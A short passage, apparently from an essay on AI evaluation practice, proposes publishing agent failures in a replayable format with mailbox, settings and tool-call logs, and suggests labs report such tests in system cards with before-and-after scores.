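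Community projects could lower this barrier by publishing failures in a format that others can replay, including an artificial mailbox, the settings and the full sequence of tool calls. The OpenClaw Foundation has set up a council on evaluations, which could agree on such a format. A lab that used one of these failures as a test could report it in a system card, the document that describes how a company tested a new model. Identifying the original incident there and giving the model's scores before and after training would provide much better evidence of absorption than a hire or a sponsorship.
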